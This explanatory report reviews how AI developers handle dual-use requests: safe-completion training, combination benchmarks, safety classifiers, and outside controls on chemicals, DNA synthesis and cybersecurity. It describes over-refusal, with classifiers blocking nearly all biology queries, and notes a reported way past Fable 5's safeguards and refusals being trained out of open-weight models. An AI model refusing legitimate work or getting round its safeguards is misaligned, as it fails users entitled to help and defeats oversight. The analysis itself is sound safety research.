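Suppose a user asks a dual-use question. Using invented numbers, a fully detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a general explanation scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6 respectively, so training favours the general explanation. In traditional refusal training, the model can only choose between the fully detailed answer and the refusal.

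OpenAI changed its policy on illicit activity to match, replacing the test of whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing with whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work but may not give a usable procedure. If the user states a harmful aim, the model should decline even the general information.

To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, which another model sorted into benign, dual-use and malicious. On dual-use requests, the safe-completion version gave safer answers, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. Among released models, GPT-5 answered dual-use requests safely 9 percentage points more often than o3, but those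 two models also differ in many other ways.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two experimental versions' answers to requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer in 30%.

Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with 620 requests related to biological risks, some of which only looked dangerous. The two experimental versions were about equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A grading model rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

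Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the scale assigns scores. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so a model can gain a point on malicious requests just by adding that information. This matters less for dual-use requests, where the aim is to give a partial answer.

On malicious requests about illicit activity, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the version trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild. The reward formula may partly explain the failures, because it multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores and so lets a model gain reward by giving up a little safety for a lot more helpfulness. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets a reward of 0.54, much more than a bare refusal.

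Grading the model's answer suits dangerous combinations because the model often joins the parts in its answer. A grader can penalise an answer that joins them and reward one that explains them separately. But safe completion works mainly by leaving out detail, and some combinations need hardly any detail. For example, the warning on a bottle of bleach already names the products that are dangerous to mix with it.

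To make refusals more useful, *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives. It does not change which requests the model refuses.

### A harmless picture with a harmless question

Both refusal training and safe completion depend on something recognising the combination. The most direct tests of this pair pictures with text. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark covering nine categories of risk, including suicide and crime. The pictures contain no violence or other explicit harm, and the text doesn't encourage anything illegal or dangerous, so the danger comes only from the two together.

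*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, studied the same problem and also included borderline material. According to the summary published with the paper, models judged single pictures or texts correctly more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% when they had to consider picture and text together. In 34% of their errors, the models had classified the individual inputs correctly, so the mistake lay in combining them.

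Changing a model's instructions didn't solve this. When Palaskar and colleagues framed the instructions differently, the share of borderline content that Gemini 1.5 blocked fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but the share of unsafe content it refused also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. The new framing seems mostly to have made the model more permissive.

Models newer than Gemini 1.5 have similar trouble. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests whether models can spot sets of pictures that are harmless separately but harmful together. When the pictures in each set were joined into a single image, GPT-5.4 caught 58.5% of the unsafe sets, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 64.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71.4%. Each wrongly flagged 9–10% of the safe sets. Four commercial moderation filters caught only 10% to 30% of the unsafe sets.

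Even the best of the three models missed more than a quarter of the combinations when given all the parts, which is a serious problem for any rule that depends on a model noticing them. Current models may do better, since all three are from an earlier generation.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where it judges a picture and a question together. They built 57 pairs of examples in which one word decides whether the question is safe. In one pair, the picture shows a protective railing at the edge of a drop, and the user asks about standing either "behind" or "beyond" it. Another 60 pairs keep the question and change the picture.

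They ran the safe and unsafe versions through three models, copied some of the activations from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. In earlier layers, copying the activations for the changed word or the edited part of the picture shifted the verdict. In later layers, the effect came from the last token of the input, from which the model produces its verdict. An adjustment calculated from other pairs also shifted the verdict there, so the later layers seem to contain a general signal for "unsafe together" as well as information about the particular pair.

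That is encouraging because training could in principle strengthen such a signal without changing what the model knows about railings. But the copying experiments included only pairs that the models had already judged correctly. A simple program that read the signal also predicted the model's judgment better than it predicted the right answer. A developer who read the signal would therefore learn what the model had decided, even when the decision was wrong.

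These tests probably overstate the difficulty for written requests in one way, because the model first has to interpret a picture. But they also understate it, because anyone can see why standing beyond the railing is dangerous, while it may take an expert to see why two pieces of chemistry are dangerous together.

### Classifiers that screen the conversation

Developers supplement the model's own judgement with other safeguards. OpenAI says it combines trained refusals with separate classifiers and later detection of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor what the user asks and what the main model produces, and block the exchange if they detect something potentially harmful.

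Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With a wider margin, the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer.

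Reports differed on how common the false alarms were. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to another model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw a switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

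These figures are compatible because most people don't ask about biology, but for a biologist the model was close to unusable. Without its classifiers, the same model refused only 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's later tests. An over-refusal rate measured on the model alone can therefore be a very poor guide to what its users experience.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. The number of biology requests sent to another model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. That total includes requests the classifier correctly blocked, so the figure isn't a false-alarm rate. Anthropic expected everyday health questions and biology lessons to get through much more often, but Fable 5 continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design.

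Anthropic says it is often hard to tell good uses of biology from bad ones. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks everything about toxins would also block that research. In November 2026, the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still said that many biology and cybersecurity queries would go to less capable models.

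A block this broad covers a whole subject rather than a combination, much as RMU and the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules come closer to targeting a combination. Fable 5.1 may look for weaknesses in a program's source code, but its classifiers block the same search in a compiled program, the form in which software runs. Anthropic treats the second kind of search as more likely to be an attack because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Both searches use the same skill, and the rule depends on what the user combines it with. Anthropic acknowledges that the rule still blocks some people who have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

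A combination is harder for any of these safeguards to recognise when it is spread over separate requests. OpenAI has added a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. It also reports that Astra improved at handling conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger.

### A rule that can change, and knowledge that remains

One of the best arguments for refusal is that a developer can correct it quickly. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, although it also flags more harmless programming requests. The August update loosened a different set of rules. In both cases, Anthropic retrained only a classifier, not the main model.

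A developer can also apply different rules to different people, and offer vetted researchers the same model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI makes Astra more cautious with users it considers higher-risk.

The same flexibility means that the hazardous knowledge remains in the model. Anyone who gets past the safeguards can use all of it, along with the model's ability to combine facts. OpenAI tested its models on requests designed to get prohibited help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and Astra refused 91.5%, which still leaves about one in twelve that Astra didn't refuse. Other safeguards may stop many of those, which is why companies use several at once.

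Most of this protection disappears for an open-weight model. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, and someone who downloads the model doesn't have to run them. That person can also train the refusals away, and the developer can't withdraw the copy or update its rules.

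## How do chemistry, biology and cybersecurity differ?

The harm someone can do after removing a model's safeguards depends partly on what they need besides the model. In chemistry and biology, they also need materials, equipment and practice, while an attack on software may need little more than a computer and a connection to the target.

The fields also differ in whether anyone outside the AI company can step in. A chemical supplier or a company that makes DNA can turn down an order, but someone who breaks into a website may not have to buy anything.

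### Chemistry: controlling the use and leaving the parts on sale

Most of the knowledge behind a chemical hazard is ordinary. Students learn how classes of compounds react, how to purify a product and which substances are toxic, and industry uses the same knowledge to make medicines, dyes and plastics. Making a weapon also takes suitable starting materials, equipment and enough skill to handle something very poisonous. Bleach and ammonia are an exception, since many homes have both, mixing them takes no skill, and the warning on the label is about the only safeguard.

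The Chemical Weapons Convention, the main treaty regulating the materials for chemical weapons, has been in force since 1997. NACWC's *Introduction*, from India's national authority for the treaty, explains that member states must make sure people develop, produce and use toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) only for permitted purposes. In the treaty text that NACWC reproduces, those purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Whether a chemical is lawful can therefore depend on what it is meant for.

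The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they mainly determine how closely inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch a chemical. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A poison that isn't on any list is still a weapon if someone makes it for that purpose.

Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals that people have used as weapons, or easily could, and that have few or no peaceful uses. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives each country's limit as one tonne produced per year and one tonne held at any time. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but also have peaceful industrial uses. Industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

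For Schedules 2 and 3, the treaty mostly relies on reporting. The table gives the yearly amounts above which a site must file a declaration and those above which it can be inspected. The declaration thresholds come from the UK government's Schedule 2 guidance (2025) and its *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). The inspection thresholds come from NACWC.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
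|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, those with special thresholds | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, all others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A factory that uses five tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical in a year must declare it but falls below the threshold for inspection. The factory can keep operating, and the chemical stays on sale. The thresholds only determine which factories must declare their use or be open to inspection, and the ban on making weapons applies to any amount.

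The Chemical Weapons Convention already does what AI developers would like to do, because it acts on the harmful use and leaves the ingredients available. It also shows why a list isn't enough, since lists can be slow to change. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that member states first amended the treaty's lists in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1.

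Some entries cover a whole family of chemicals, which keeps the lists from falling even further behind. OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023. Under the criteria in the *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical can also qualify for Schedule 1 partly because its structure and likely properties are close to those of one already there. The rule about purpose covers any chemicals the lists still miss.

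Much of this doesn't carry over to a language model. Chemical production needs a site that inspectors can visit and deliveries that someone can count. A model's answer has no physical quantity to measure, and nobody can inspect what a stranger does with a downloaded copy of the model. Thresholds in tonnes also seem much better suited to monitoring states and factories than to catching one person with a small amount. For that person, the main obstacles are probably the suppliers' own checks and the difficulty of the work.

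There is little evidence on language models and dual-use chemistry. Li and colleagues left it out of their unlearning experiments, and Anthropic reported no separate result for it from its filtering experiment.

On its page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists chemistry, biology and cybersecurity as areas where the model is capable enough to be dangerous. But the harms it then mentions are cyberattacks and bioweapons, and its verification programmes are for security teams and life scientists. Harmful chemistry looks hard to separate from harmless chemistry inside a model, because the same general principles explain medicines and poisons. This judgement is based on how chemists learn their subject, and no experiment has properly tested it.

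### Biology: organisms have labels and skills don't

Growing cells, copying DNA and purifying proteins are everyday work in hospitals and universities. A dangerous project usually differs from a harmless one in the organism or toxin involved, and biologists label those carefully. Those labels let Maiwald and colleagues filter viral proteins cleanly out of their training data.

General laboratory skill can't be filtered out by organism name. Advice on keeping a culture free of contamination, for example, is much the same for any organism, and it appears in many manuals and student handouts. A developer could remove data about a short list of organisms and leave most of biology intact, but removing general laboratory skill would make the model much less useful to most biologists.

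Even with DNA, the boundary between dangerous and harmless is clear only when sequences are classified by the organism they came from. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) points out that some export rules cover sequences that "endow or enhance pathogenicity", meaning they help an organism cause disease. Those rules don't make clear which sequences qualify. Dangerous organisms also have many genes that just keep a cell running. Some screening programs sensibly spare these harmless parts by rating them as a lower concern, but the programs don't share a common scale.

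A biological project requires physical material, a laboratory and practical skill as well as information. A test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, gives some idea of how much the information alone helps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Expert teams used the model to write reports on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths.

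Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier test with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

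The model saved experts a lot of reading but didn't give them a plan they could easily carry out. The graders assessed written reports, so we don't know what would have happened in the lab, and some of the teams' trouble came from the software around the model. The estimated time saved also nearly doubled from one model to the other, so the feasibility scores may not stay low.

### Screening orders for DNA

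Anyone who starts from a written genetic sequence needs the DNA itself. Laboratories usually order it from companies that make it to specification, though some now make it on a benchtop machine. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe DNA synthesis as the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that an order also reveals what someone wants and who they are.

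The company screens each order by comparing the sequence with known *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and by confirming the customer's identity. A customer who orders a sequence of concern has to provide more information, such as evidence of relevant research and a reason for needing that sequence. Most customers never order one, so screening adds very little work for them.

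The decision depends on the combination of sequence and buyer. A sequence that would be alarming in an order from an unknown buyer may be routine in one from a vaccine laboratory.

Even a company that can phone its customers has difficulty judging their purpose. Carter and colleagues report that customers often describe their intended use only as "research purposes". Checking that an email address matches an institution can also fail, because researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses even when they work at a well-known university. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess a set of flagged sequences and left with new respect for the people who do this professionally.

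A DNA synthesis company can partly verify a customer by asking the customer's biosafety officer to approve the order. A chatbot usually has only what the user types, so it is less able to judge the same person.

### The DNA rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national policy on screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what it requires. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

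- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

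The policy improves on the 2024 framework it replaces, which relied heavily on suppliers vouching for themselves. But it applies only to people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier and says bills in both chambers already contain much of the necessary text.

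*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, describes other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in laboratories, and that biologists can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which help against natural outbreaks too.

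Checking orders one at a time can't show what several harmless-looking orders amount to together, so the 2024 framework had included a plan to add checks for such combinations in October 2026.

Screening rules differ in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins report that Britain has voluntary guidance and that a proposed European Union law would make screening mandatory, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated arguments about genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, though some of its largest suppliers have joined an industry group that screens orders.

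Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30–40% of purchases and that US rules might affect about half of the world's orders, since foreign suppliers want American customers. This estimate applies better to a law covering the whole American market than to the November policy, which excludes private buyers.

According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, most countries still enforce screening mainly through export controls, so a supplier faces a penalty only for shipping dangerous material abroad without a licence. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, published by the funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to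 get for legitimate customers.

Despite its gaps, this kind of screening works the same way whichever AI model a customer has used, if any, so it would still apply to someone who had trained the refusals out of an open-weight model. It also leaves textbooks, papers and AI models' knowledge of biology untouched.

### Cybersecurity: the same skill finds a flaw and exploits it

Two lawyers may read a contract for loopholes, one to close them before the client signs and the other to exploit them afterwards. Until one of them finds a loophole, both do the same work. They work out what the contract is meant to do, look for a case where the wording permits something else, and check that this reading would stand up in court.

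Security research is very similar. Defenders and attackers both work out how a program should behave, look for cases where it doesn't, and confirm that the fault is real before the defender repairs it or the attacker exploits it. Ordinary programmers also need the background knowledge, such as how software stores data, how networks carry it, and how systems check identity and permissions.

Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity share many skills, but not all. Defenders are mainly the ones who need to repair a flaw without breaking the rest of the program, while staying unnoticed in someone else's network is mainly an attacker's skill, although companies also hire people to practise it on them. If a developer removed only the skills that attackers use most, the model could still find flaws, which is often the hardest part of an attack, so it could still help attackers a great deal. Removing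 that ability too would stop the model from helping defenders find flaws in their own software.

The unlearning results roughly fit this prediction, since RMU also damaged the models' knowledge of ordinary computer security. In ConceptGuard, safe explanations of encryption separated well from misuse on one model, but that separation is much easier for encryption than for finding security flaws.

Anthropic's announcements show how the harmful and harmless uses of cybersecurity knowledge overlap. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company warned that people could use the model's cybersecurity ability to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. The same announcement credited its models with helping defenders secure critically important software. By November, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. (CVE is a public catalogue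 of known software flaws.) A model that scores higher is more useful both to companies checking their own software and to attackers.

In cybersecurity, the owner's permission usually separates a legitimate test from an attack. That permission isn't a fact about the software and was never in the training data, so neither unlearning nor data filtering can act on it. A classifier can only look for clues to it, such as whether the user has the source code.

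In cybersecurity, most safeguards outside the AI company are at the target, such as software updates, access controls and people watching for intrusions. These can stop an attack, but nobody is in the position of a DNA supplier, who sees the order before anything happens. The AI company is often the only outside party that can refuse to help, so it matters much more who can use its model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

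*Trusted access* means giving vetted users a capability that the developer restricts for everyone else. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent an early version of Mythos to about 150 organisations in April 2026. At the time, the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. It launched a public version less than three months after taking that position, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

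That public version was Fable 5. Anthropic released it in June alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders. The company still offers one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

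In most Claude applications, Anthropic sends flagged Fable 5.2 requests to Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if they concern biology. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, much as DNA suppliers keep records of orders.

Because the two versions have the same weights, comparing them gives a fairly direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on the Terminal-Bench benchmark because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. On a related test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The smaller gap isn't evidence that the safeguards improved, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

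Trusted access has the same basic design as the Chemical Weapons Convention and DNA screening. The capability continues to exist, and the rules depend on who wants it and why. Trusted access therefore avoids the main drawback of unlearning, which takes the capability away from defenders as well as attackers.

Limiting a model to approved users probably also has the problems of customer screening. A large bank's security team can easily prove what it does, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may find that much harder, even though plenty of important software depends on volunteers. Vetting also can't guarantee that approved users won't misuse the model. Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

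### Comparing the three fields

The ratings in this table are judgements informed by the experiments on unlearning, filtering and refusal, and by the controls outside the model.

| Field | How separable the hazard looks | Strength of the evidence | Safeguard that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Poor within a model, better for materials, which the treaty can list and count | Weak: the main experiments leave chemistry out or combine it with other subjects | Control of materials and their use |
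| Biology | Moderate for data about particular organisms, poor for laboratory skill | Moderate: several experiments, mostly on stand-ins and small models | Screening of DNA orders and customers |
| Cybersecurity | Poor, because finding a flaw serves both sides | Moderate: unlearning damaged ordinary security knowledge, but few tests separate attack from defence | Control over who can use the most capable models, together with quick repairs |

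The choice of DNA screening for biology roughly matches the view in the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026), which names DNA synthesis controls and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch. It also warns that enforcement is falling behind as the work gets technically easier.

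Chemistry and biology look safer than cybersecurity largely because someone still has to do the physical work. Mehta and Hopkins warn that automated laboratories and AI agents add to the risk. If a customer could send instructions to a laboratory and have machines carry them out, the need for practical skill would protect people much less than it does now, and the laboratory would need to screen its customers as carefully as a DNA supplier does.
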